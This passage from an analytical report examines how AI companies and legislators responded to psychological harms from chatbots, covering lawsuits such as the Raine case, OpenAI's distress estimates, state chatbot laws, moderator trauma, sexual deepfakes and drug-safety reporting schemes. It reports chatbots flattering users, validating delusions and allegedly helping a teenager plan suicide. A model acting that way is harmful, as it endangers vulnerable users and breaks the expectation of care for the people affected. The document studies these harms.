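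The idea that the industry took notice only at this point comes largely from Wilkins's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, published the following week. The article reported that the industry and its investors had said little about the problem until recently, and called the reaction to Lewis unprecedented. Some people who reacted discussed status directly. Yudkowsky wrote that the case contradicted the belief that chatbots harmed only people of such low status that AI companies should be allowed to harm them. The software engineer Wilson Hobbs asked readers to think of the thousands of people in similar trouble who were not well known.

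TBPN Digest's *AI-induced psychosis* (2025) predicted that a case like this would be the turning point, stating that the industry would treat the problem more urgently once there was a credible report about a prominent figure whom investors knew personally. It appears to be a written summary of an episode of TBPN, a talk show about the technology business, and it names no speaker, so the wording may be the summariser's. The prediction is poor evidence of foresight because the summary is dated 17 July, two days after Lewis posted his video, though whoever made it may not have seen the video or may have preferred not to name him. The same summary states that AI companies were probably taking the problem seriously already.

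When Futurism, the website that published both of Wilkins's articles, asked OpenAI about Lewis, the company sent a statement it had used for earlier stories.

### The Raine lawsuit and the safeguards that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update could not have contributed. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot also sometimes suggested a crisis line.

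That day OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025). The company had planned to wait until after its next major update, but published sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", and promised parental controls. This is the clearest evidence in the record that particular victims sped up an acknowledgement, though the company also had reason to hurry because a lawsuit was about to make the news.

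The weakness in long conversations also helps reconcile the lawsuit with a study published the same day. The study, described in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), found that three popular chatbots generally avoided answering the riskiest questions about suicide. A chatbot can do well on such a test and still respond unsafely to someone who has been talking to it for months.

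OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September. In October it updated its model to recognise distress better and appointed eight experts to advise it on wellbeing. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* that none of them specialised in suicide prevention.

OpenAI also came under pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In August 2025 it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model that some users found cold. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a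 goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company may try to blame the victim even when its accuser is a dead child's family. In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied that it had caused Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

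### Whether the industry acted only because of Lewis

| Date | Warnings and pressure | People affected, or thought to be | Company steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | OpenAI staff debate the risks of companion apps | Distressed Replika users | OpenAI and Replika part ways |
| March 2023 | Belgian press report | Man in his thirties | Chai adds a crisis message |
| August 2023 | Østergaard's editorial | | |
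| February 2024 | | Setzer dies | |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues | | Character.AI announces safeguards |
| March 2025 | OpenAI–MIT study, complaint to the Federal Trade Commission | Users email Altman | Altman asks staff to investigate |
| April–May 2025 | Complaints about sycophancy, *Rolling Stone* report | Raine dies | OpenAI withdraws update and names mental health as a safety concern |
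| June–early July 2025 | *New York Times* report | Ordinary users with delusions | OpenAI briefs staff on safety work and announces hiring a psychiatrist |
| 15 July 2025 | Peers voice alarm | Lewis, in his peers' reading | OpenAI repeats an earlier statement |
| 4–7 August 2025 | | | OpenAI admits missing signs of delusion, adds break reminders and releases GPT-5 |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | | OpenAI admits that safeguards can weaken and promises parental controls |
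| September–October 2025 | | | OpenAI adds parental controls, updates its model and publishes estimates |

AI companies had taken some steps before one of their own seemed affected, so the claim is false if it means they did nothing until then. By the time Lewis posted his video, Character.AI had added safeguards, and OpenAI had withdrawn an update and named mental health as a safety concern. OpenAI had also hired a full-time psychiatrist to study ChatGPT's effects on users, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*. Some of these steps were modest, and hiring one psychiatrist does not make a product safer, but OpenAI was plainly aware of the problem.

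OpenAI's statement of 4 August is more likely to have been influenced by Lewis, because it came only 20 days after the video. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also introduced the break reminders that its researchers had proposed months earlier. Lewis's case may well have helped to revive that proposal, since a major investor's apparent distress is hard for executives to ignore. However, the statement also describes tests that OpenAI had built with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, which it could hardly have organised in 20 days. GPT-5, released three days after the statement, had also taken months to train.

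Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the MIT study, the sycophantic update, and reports online and in emails of users' troubling conversations led OpenAI to understand the problem. Lewis's posts could have been among those reports, but the study, the update and the first emails came earlier. If courts obtain the messages in which OpenAI employees discussed the August decisions, that evidence could settle whether Lewis's posts had any influence.

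The claim is more plausible for investors and engineers outside the AI companies. Lewis was a colleague to them, and several wrote about him as a colleague, asking his friends to visit him. But "only" is too strong even for this group, since Yudkowsky and some former executives had spoken out before July.

### What OpenAI's estimates measured

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published the first large estimates of how often its users showed signs of distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as the company reported at the time.

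| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users active in a given week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI counted signs in what people wrote, and nobody examined the users, so the estimates do not show how many people were ill or how many ChatGPT had made ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and some of them use ChatGPT. Platformer said it was an open question to what extent chatbots trigger or worsen such conditions.

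Detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would flag 0.02% + 0.05% = 0.07% of users, and about five out of seven of them would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives, but its statement gave no error rate. The system could also have missed many people, which would make the true number higher. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues note in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) that nobody outside the company has validated the estimates.

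OpenAI drew its sample after it had released GPT-5, so the figures describe users of a less sycophantic model. They cannot show how many people were in difficulty in the spring, when the more sycophantic versions were in use. In OpenAI's April test of HH, some users got the new version while others kept the old one. If OpenAI has kept the conversations, it could check whether signs of delusion were more common among people who got HH. That comparison would be much better evidence of cause than a single percentage.

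The statement also reported that automated graders judged 92% of the October model's answers acceptable on a set of difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, so the gap exaggerates the change in everyday use. Clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about mental health. They agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, so no model could meet every expert's standards.

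### Lawsuits and government action to December 2026

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Google's parent company and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for effects on children. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies in December that sycophantic and delusional AI output was a danger to the public. The association asked for stronger safeguards, but its letter was not legally binding.

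Private claims against OpenAI continued, and by late November 2025 the company faced five wrongful-death suits. In June 2026 another mother sued, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Later that year a man alleged that ChatGPT had broken California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges*. On 16 October Tech Justice Law, an organisation that sues technology companies, announced three more cases. One alleges that a 15-year-old boy came to see death as freedom after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, adults who are now recovering allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The three cases were due to join a group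 of suits that a San Francisco court is handling together.

State governments also sued AI companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that their complaints also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. As with the states' case against Meta over social media, a claim that the company misled customers may be easier to win than one that it caused a particular person's illness. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

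The Federal Trade Commission opened a broader investigation in the summer of 2026 and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the Commission asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Psychological harm may be only a small part of the investigation. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

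### The five stages, company by company

| Company | Private knowledge | Public acknowledgement | Change to the product | Compensation | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by spring 2025 | Partial, from April 2025 | Yes, from April 2025 | No known payment, lawsuits pending | Partial, state laws |
| Character.AI | Aware of a death by October 2024 | No admission of fault | Yes, from October 2024 | Yes, settlements agreed in January 2026 | Partial, state laws |
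| Google | Unclear | No admission of fault | Unclear | Yes, in the Character.AI cases | Partial, state laws |
| Chai | Aware of a death by March 2023 | No admission of fault | Yes, crisis message in 2023 | No known payment | Partial, state laws |
| Anthropic | Tested for sycophancy from 2022 | Discusses the risk publicly | Yes, instructions on signs of psychosis in 2025 | No known payment | Partial, state laws |

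OpenAI's acknowledgement is partial because the company has admitted faults in its product without admitting that they injured anyone. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed the August statement as an admission that ChatGPT was harming vulnerable users, but in it OpenAI admitted only that ChatGPT had missed signs of delusion or dependency. In court, the company disputes that its product caused the alleged harm. It has good reason not to admit injury while so many claims are open, and Character.AI and Google similarly agreed to pay without admitting fault. The cost view predicted this order, in which companies admit product faults or pay claims before they admit harm.

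OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model about 20 months after Østergaard's editorial, and two years after the editorial it admitted that its chatbot had missed signs of delusion. The first press reports of delusions appeared in May 2025, three months before that admission. By either count, the delay was short compared with those for asbestos or tobacco, but the changes have been incomplete. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a test in which every chatbot reinforced simulated users' delusions to some extent. On average, the chatbots in that test offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the places where it would have been appropriate.

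The binding rules cover only part of the problem. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and other provisions protect minors, but neither state's law limits sycophancy towards an adult who is losing touch with reality.

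## Which AI psychological harms get priority

State laws do so little for an adult who is losing touch with reality. This may be because legislators sympathise more with children, the evidence about adults is too weak, protecting adults costs companies too much, or adults have nobody campaigning for them. The four views therefore lead to different predictions about which AI psychological harms companies and governments will deal with first.

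| View | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Suicidal crises in minors, sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and celebrities | Trauma in outsourced workers, worsening of existing mental illness |
| Clarity | Workers' trauma, sexual deepfakes | Emotional dependence, worsening of existing mental illness |
| Cost | Harms with a cheap remedy, such as a crisis message or deleting a picture | Emotional dependence, because the remedy reduces use |
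| Organised pressure | Harms that concern parents' groups, unions or state attorneys general | Harms to people who are isolated or ashamed |

Workers' trauma is the best test of whether priority depends on the victims' standing or on how clear the evidence is, since the industry would recognise it late if standing decides and early if clarity does. Worsening of existing illness is a poor test because recognition would come late in both cases. Stigma lowers the standing of people who are already ill, and they often get worse anyway, which makes the cause less clear.

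### The people who report harm

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. The median age of the affected people was 35, and only 13 (7%) were under 18. Clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and 50 of those described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 39 people were hospitalised, 31 lost a job, and four died by suicide.

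These reports are a signal, but they cannot show how common the harm is. Nobody knows how many people had similar experiences but never contacted the group, so there is no total to compare with the 185. People who blamed something other than the chatbot would have had no reason to write. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis, and the clinicians agreed only moderately about which accounts described delusions. The reports also cannot show that a chatbot caused any of the four deaths.

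Minors may be at as much risk as adults, even though few of the reports involve them. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites surveys in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 and about half of adults used chatbots. With roughly 21 million Americans in that age group and 265 million adults, teenagers make up about 9% of users (13.4 million out of 146 million). If teenagers and adults were equally likely to come to harm and to report it, minors would account for about 9% of the reports, close to the actual 7%. But parents of an injured child may go to a lawyer instead of a support group, so the risk for minors could still be higher.

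Hospital records can include cases of chatbot harm that nobody has complained about. Østergaard's group searched notes written from September 2022 to June 2025 about 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, and judged the notes on 38 of them to be compatible with harm. The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to relieve loneliness.

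In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, because the study could find only cases that staff had written down. He is probably right that they missed many, but the records can't show how many, or whether the patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Publicity can explain few of the cases, since the search ended only weeks after the first press reports of delusions. At least a quarter of all the patients whose records were searched were 17 or younger, but at least three quarters of the 38 were 22 or older.

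An American study found a similar age pattern. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis, according to their notes. The median age was 27.5 and the youngest was 17. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off an illness in a previously healthy person in only three.

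Doctors have described individual cases of such previously healthy people. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed mania and came to believe that he had found a way to protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full-time.

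### Whom the chatbot laws protect

Hardly any of the new chatbot laws protect only minors. JCOTS counted about 100 state bills in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July, ten of them with specific provisions for minors. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compares twelve laws, one of them still awaiting a governor's signature, and finds that all twelve combine duties towards every user with extra duties towards minors. Two of the twelve come from California and New York, which first legislated in 2025, and the other ten are probably the ten that JCOTS counted. If so, none of the 16 laws of 2026 protects only minors. An earlier New Hampshire law does, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), it makes chatbot providers liable if their systems knowingly encourage a child to do something harmful, such as self-harm.

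The protections themselves are much less equal. Eichen and Leong describe the usual division as follows:

| Duty | All users | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Yes | Yes, more often |
| Respond to expressions of self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sexual content | No | Yes |
| Avoid certain manipulative ways of keeping users engaged | No | Yes |
| Avoid certain human-like behaviours | No | Yes |

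Most of the measures that could reduce emotional dependence therefore apply only to minors. None of the duties in the table would stop a chatbot from agreeing with an adult's delusion. A notice that the chatbot is an AI might have done little for the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports who thought the AI was conscious, because they could accept that it was an AI and still believe it was conscious.

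Congress has focused on minors even more. Three of the four federal bills that JCOTS describes are specific to minors, including the only one that had passed either house by August 2026. Sponsors may also mention children to win support for protecting everyone. One Virginia bill had "Minors" in its title, but the version that legislators held over for study had no provisions specific to minors. It would have required companies to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent.

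The clarity view doesn't explain this pattern well, because the evidence was thin for both age groups. JCOTS describes the evidence on how minors experience chatbots as limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on delusions, six conceptual and one based on simulated users.

State legislators also had a legal reason to concentrate on minors. In December 2025 a presidential executive order discouraged states from imposing heavy AI regulation but exempted child safety. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* warns that federal law is more likely to override laws covering all users, such as Oregon's, although the order cannot override them by itself. The order may have strengthened the focus on minors, but it didn't start it. California had passed its law, with extra duties towards minors, two months earlier, and at least seven other states used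 that law as a model. Sympathy for children is a plausible explanation for the exemption itself.

The cost view explains the division of duties about as well as the standing view does. Notices and crisis messages cost little, so companies can accept having to show them to everyone. Making a chatbot less engaging could lose companies a lot of business, but much less if the rule covers only teenagers, who are about 9% of users. Organised pressure probably contributed too. Parents of children who had died, including Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, while adults recovering from delusions had no comparably prominent campaign.

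### The case for protecting minors first

A legislator could have reasons other than sympathy for putting minors first. JCOTS notes that the parts of the brain that help with impulse control and critical thinking are still developing in adolescence, and that minors are more easily manipulated. In one survey, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what chatbots told them. The law also generally lets adults accept risks that it doesn't let children accept. An adult may want a flattering or romantic chatbot, and in the United States the First Amendment may protect a right to hear what it says.

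This is a good argument for the extra duties towards minors, but a weaker one for leaving adults with so little protection, because people do not stop being vulnerable at 18. Psychotic disorders most often begin between the late teens and the early thirties, which fits the ages in the Vanderbilt records. Consent is also less meaningful once someone is ill. A person who chose a friendly chatbot while well did not agree to have it confirm their delusions later, and may no longer recognise that something is wrong. Morrin and colleagues' clinicians found this loss of insight in 75 of the 185 reports.

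A practical objection is also that companies can estimate a user's age more easily than they can diagnose an illness, and that asking about psychiatric history would invade people's privacy. But a rule could apply to what people write, which requires no diagnosis, and OpenAI already looks for signs of psychosis in conversations. JCOTS instead suggests limiting sycophancy by default for everyone and letting users change the setting. Adults would keep their choice, but someone who was already delusional might choose the more agreeable version.

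Vulnerability and consent can justify protecting minors first, whatever legislators' actual motives were. To tell whether legislators acted for these reasons or out of sympathy, we would have to see whether they extend protection to other vulnerable people as the evidence improves.

### Moderators and data workers

People who review violent and sexual material for technology companies reported trauma long before anyone reported AI-associated delusions. Some remove social media posts and others label examples used to train AI systems, though the same contractors often do both. Journalists were describing moderators' distress by 2014. In September 2018 Selena Scola, who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after reviewing Facebook posts in California, sued the company. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United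 States, at least $1,000 each. It also agreed to changes such as muting videos by default, but admitted no wrongdoing.

Moderators in Kenya have waited longer. Daniel Motaung sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in May 2022, and more than 180 others brought a second case the following year. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that people who had moderated content for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT were demanding that the companies acknowledge the damage. According to CNN's *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (2024), the head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Because he examined them for a lawsuit, the figure doesn't show how common these conditions are among moderators in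 general.

Meta discussed a settlement, but the talks collapsed in October 2023 after the moderators rejected an offer as too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, and lost on appeal in September 2024. The moderators then expected rulings on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*. Thirty former moderators have also sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Campaigners were still calling for compensation in November 2026, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

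From late 2021, Sama's workers also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour and that some described lasting distress. OpenAI replied that it took workers' mental health seriously and had understood that Sama offered counselling. OpenAI has announced no compensation. Sama stopped moderating content in 2023, and its chief executive said she regretted taking on the work for Facebook.

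Trauma also affects people who work on newer AI products. Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI company, then worked a second shift as the human behind AI sex chatbots. Koebler writes that Asia developed insomnia and PTSD. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better mental health services and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

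Clear evidence has not been enough to make any major AI company publicly accept responsibility for a worker's illness. The companies know which workers saw the material, and since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has included pictures and videos as a possible cause of PTSD, but only when people see them as part of their job.

The American and Kenyan moderators allow a closer comparison because they did similar work for the same company. The Americans had a settlement 20 months after Scola sued, whereas the Kenyans have no announced settlement after four and a half years. Contractors employed both groups, so the lack of a direct contract cannot explain the difference. The standing view predicts it, as does Parthasarathy (2026), who argues in *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation* that the harm new technology does to marginalised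 people often goes unrecognised and uncompensated.

But Meta also had financial and legal reasons to treat the two cases differently. American class actions carry a greater risk of large damages. The Kenyan cases also include allegations of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union-busting, which make them harder to settle. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline pointed out that the outcome could affect how Meta works with moderators around the world, so an admission in Nairobi might cost the company money in other countries.

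### Sexual deepfakes before and after January 2024

Sexual deepfakes are realistic AI-made images or videos that show real people naked or having sex. They can cause severe distress even to someone who has never used the product that made them. Many people were victims before Taylor Swift, including other celebrities.

| Date | People targeted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Film actresses | Reddit bans the main forum within two months |
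| 2019 | Celebrities and private individuals | Virginia makes sharing such images a crime, and California lets victims sue |
| 2020 | More than 100,000 women, through one Telegram service | No federal law |
| September–October 2023 | Schoolgirls in Spain, New Jersey and Texas | Some of the girls and their parents start to campaign |
| January 2024 | Taylor Swift | X blocks searches for her name, Microsoft tightens an image tool, and US senators introduce a bill |
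| June 2024 | | Senators introduce the Take It Down Act |
| May 2025 | | The Act becomes law |

About ten states had laws against sexual deepfakes before January 2024, so state legislators did not need Swift's case to act. But her fame seems to have made companies act faster. One post with the images reached about 47 million views before X removed it, and X and Microsoft both took action within days. By contrast, the family of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Texas, spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nude pictures of her. Snapchat removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

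Fame did less to bring about a federal law. Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced a bill to let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Berry campaigned for the Take It Down Act with Francesca Mani, who was also 14 when boys at her New Jersey school made fake nude pictures of girls there. The House passed the Act by 409 votes to 2. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, whether the images are real or AI-made, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts the Act as the only federal law among the AI laws it tracked from 2023 to 2025.

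This fits the idea that high-status victims move executives and sympathetic victims move legislators. But the teenagers also had powerful allies, including Cruz and the president's wife, Melania Trump. Meta, Google and Snap supported the Act too, and removing a picture on request costs them little. By 2023 the tools had become much easier to use, so there were many more victims than in 2017. Uncertainty about the harm can hardly explain why a federal law came more than seven years after the first reports, since anyone could see what the images showed.

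The Act protects adult women as well as the schoolgirls who campaigned for it, which shows that a law prompted by harm to sympathetic children can also cover adults. Including adults in this law cost little. Protecting them from emotional dependence on a chatbot would cost more, which may be why most of the chatbot laws do not cover it.

The problem continued after the Act. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised pictures of women and some children from ordinary photographs. X restricted the feature about two weeks later, after governments in several countries objected.

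### Predictions to the end of 2028

All four predictions have the same deadline, 31 December 2028. Court records, company statements and the text of state laws should be enough to check them.

| Harm | Prediction | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult delusions | OpenAI settles with at least one adult who alleges that ChatGPT caused delusions, and does not admit that it did | Favours cost | Favours clarity if OpenAI admits the harm after a strong study, or standing if it settles only with minors' families |
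| Emotional dependence | At most three states restrict features that encourage dependence in adults | Favours standing or cost | Favours clarity if the rules follow strong new evidence, or pressure if they follow a campaign without it |
| Worsening of existing illness | No state gives adults who disclose a serious mental illness safeguards like those for minors | Favours standing if a strong study has confirmed the harm by the end of 2026, otherwise fits clarity too | Favours clarity if the safeguards follow such a study, or pressure if they follow lawsuits alone |
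| Workers' trauma | Meta agrees to pay the Kenyan moderators without admitting responsibility | Favours cost and pressure | Favours standing if they still have no payment, or clarity if Meta accepts responsibility because of the medical evidence |

Here, a strong study compares similar people who used different chatbots, or different versions of the same one, and finds a clear difference in their health. Without that comparison, it would be hard to tell whether legislators were ignoring people with existing illnesses or waiting for better evidence. Lawsuits may force a decision sooner. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes a case alleging that ChatGPT drew a man further into harmful conversations after he disclosed his diagnosis.

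The standing and cost views predict the same result for emotional dependence, but break reminders could help distinguish them. Reminders are cheap, so the cost view predicts that more states will require them for adults while applying more expensive restrictions only to minors. If legislators mainly respond to sympathy, most adults will not even get reminders.

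## What reporting systems in other industries have achieved

Chatbot makers and legislators have often acted only after a lawsuit, a press report or a campaign by bereaved parents. Medicine, aviation and the car industry have tried to act sooner by setting up early-warning institutions, which are bodies or rules that collect reports from people who notice harm, look for signals in them and can make someone respond. These have probably helped people notice harms sooner. There is less evidence that they have shortened the time between the first report and a change to the product, and people have died from hazards that officials already had on file.

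### The Yellow Card scheme

Britain started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after doctors had taken years to connect thalidomide with birth defects. At first, doctors and dentists could send a short form about any reaction they suspected a medicine of causing. Nurses, pharmacists, coroners, patients, parents and carers can now report too, by post, by phone or online, without having to prove that the medicine was responsible. The law requires manufacturers to report reactions. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*, a review of national schemes, explains that some medicines, mainly new ones, carry a black triangle, which means that people should report every suspected reaction. For older medicines, the regulator wants only serious or unexpected reactions, so that reports of familiar ones do not make the others harder to notice.

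The scheme also accepts reports of conditions that are common even among people who take no medicine. By January 2012 it had received reports of depressive disorders in connection with 872 medicines and of suicides in connection with 196, according to *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*.

The reports go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Like the chatbot reports to the Human Line Project, they cannot show how common a harm is, but the agency's staff can compare one drug with all the others in the same database. A widely used measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

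(a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d))

Here is an invented example for liver injury.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 98,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 10% of the reports about the new drug (20 ÷ 200) but only 2% of the reports about other drugs (2,000 ÷ 100,000), so the ratio is 5. Analysts commonly look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

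A ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. Doctors might prescribe it mainly to heavy drinkers, who have more liver disease anyway. Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a newspaper story prompted 30 more reports of liver injury from the new drug, the ratio would rise to about 11, even though the drug was no more dangerous. General under-reporting distorts it less. If doctors reported only one in twenty cases of every reaction to every drug, all four numbers would shrink in proportion and the ratio would stay at 5.

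Assessors therefore read the individual reports, for instance to see whether patients recovered after they stopped taking the medicine, and look at clinical trials and follow-up studies. The agency can then add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the medicine, make it prescription-only or remove it from sale. It publishes the data for each medicine, but as *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* points out, the reports do not prove that the medicine caused a reported reaction.

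### How many reactions go unreported

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a reporting scheme. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a commentary on drug withdrawals, cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. In Britain, doctors and patients report perhaps 10% of serious reactions and 2 to 4% of non-serious ones, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*.

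Even very severe drug reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare and often fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels off. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 cases over six years, but its national scheme received reports of only 4%. The same review describes an Australian hospital where staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions, so higher rates are possible. Doctors may fail to report a reaction because they are busy, unsure whether the drug caused it, or unfamiliar with the scheme.

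Missing reports matter less for signature harms than for common conditions.

### The time from first report to withdrawal

The best evidence on delay comes from Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs that at least one country had withdrawn, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. They then looked for the first published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal.

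| Median time | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first report of a reaction came sooner after launch for newer drugs. This may be because reporting schemes have improved and more patients now take each new drug. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time between the first report and the first withdrawal did not fall consistently. Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that drugs now leave the market sooner after launch mainly because reports appear sooner.

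More encouragingly, they found that more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole period. This may be partly an artefact, as with the recent warnings in the table of historical cases, because the list ends in 2013 and leaves out slower withdrawals that came later. Since this bias makes recent delays look shorter, it is more striking that the delays show no consistent fall.

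Deaths did not reliably lead to a quick response either. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that countries had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. These delays had not shortened over 60 years. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, and no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974.

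The delay averaged 13 years when people died from overdoses, compared with 4 years when they died at normal doses. The standing view would predict this, because others can blame someone who took too much. But an overdose death is also weaker evidence of whether a drug is safe when taken as directed, and only 12 of the drugs were in the overdose group.

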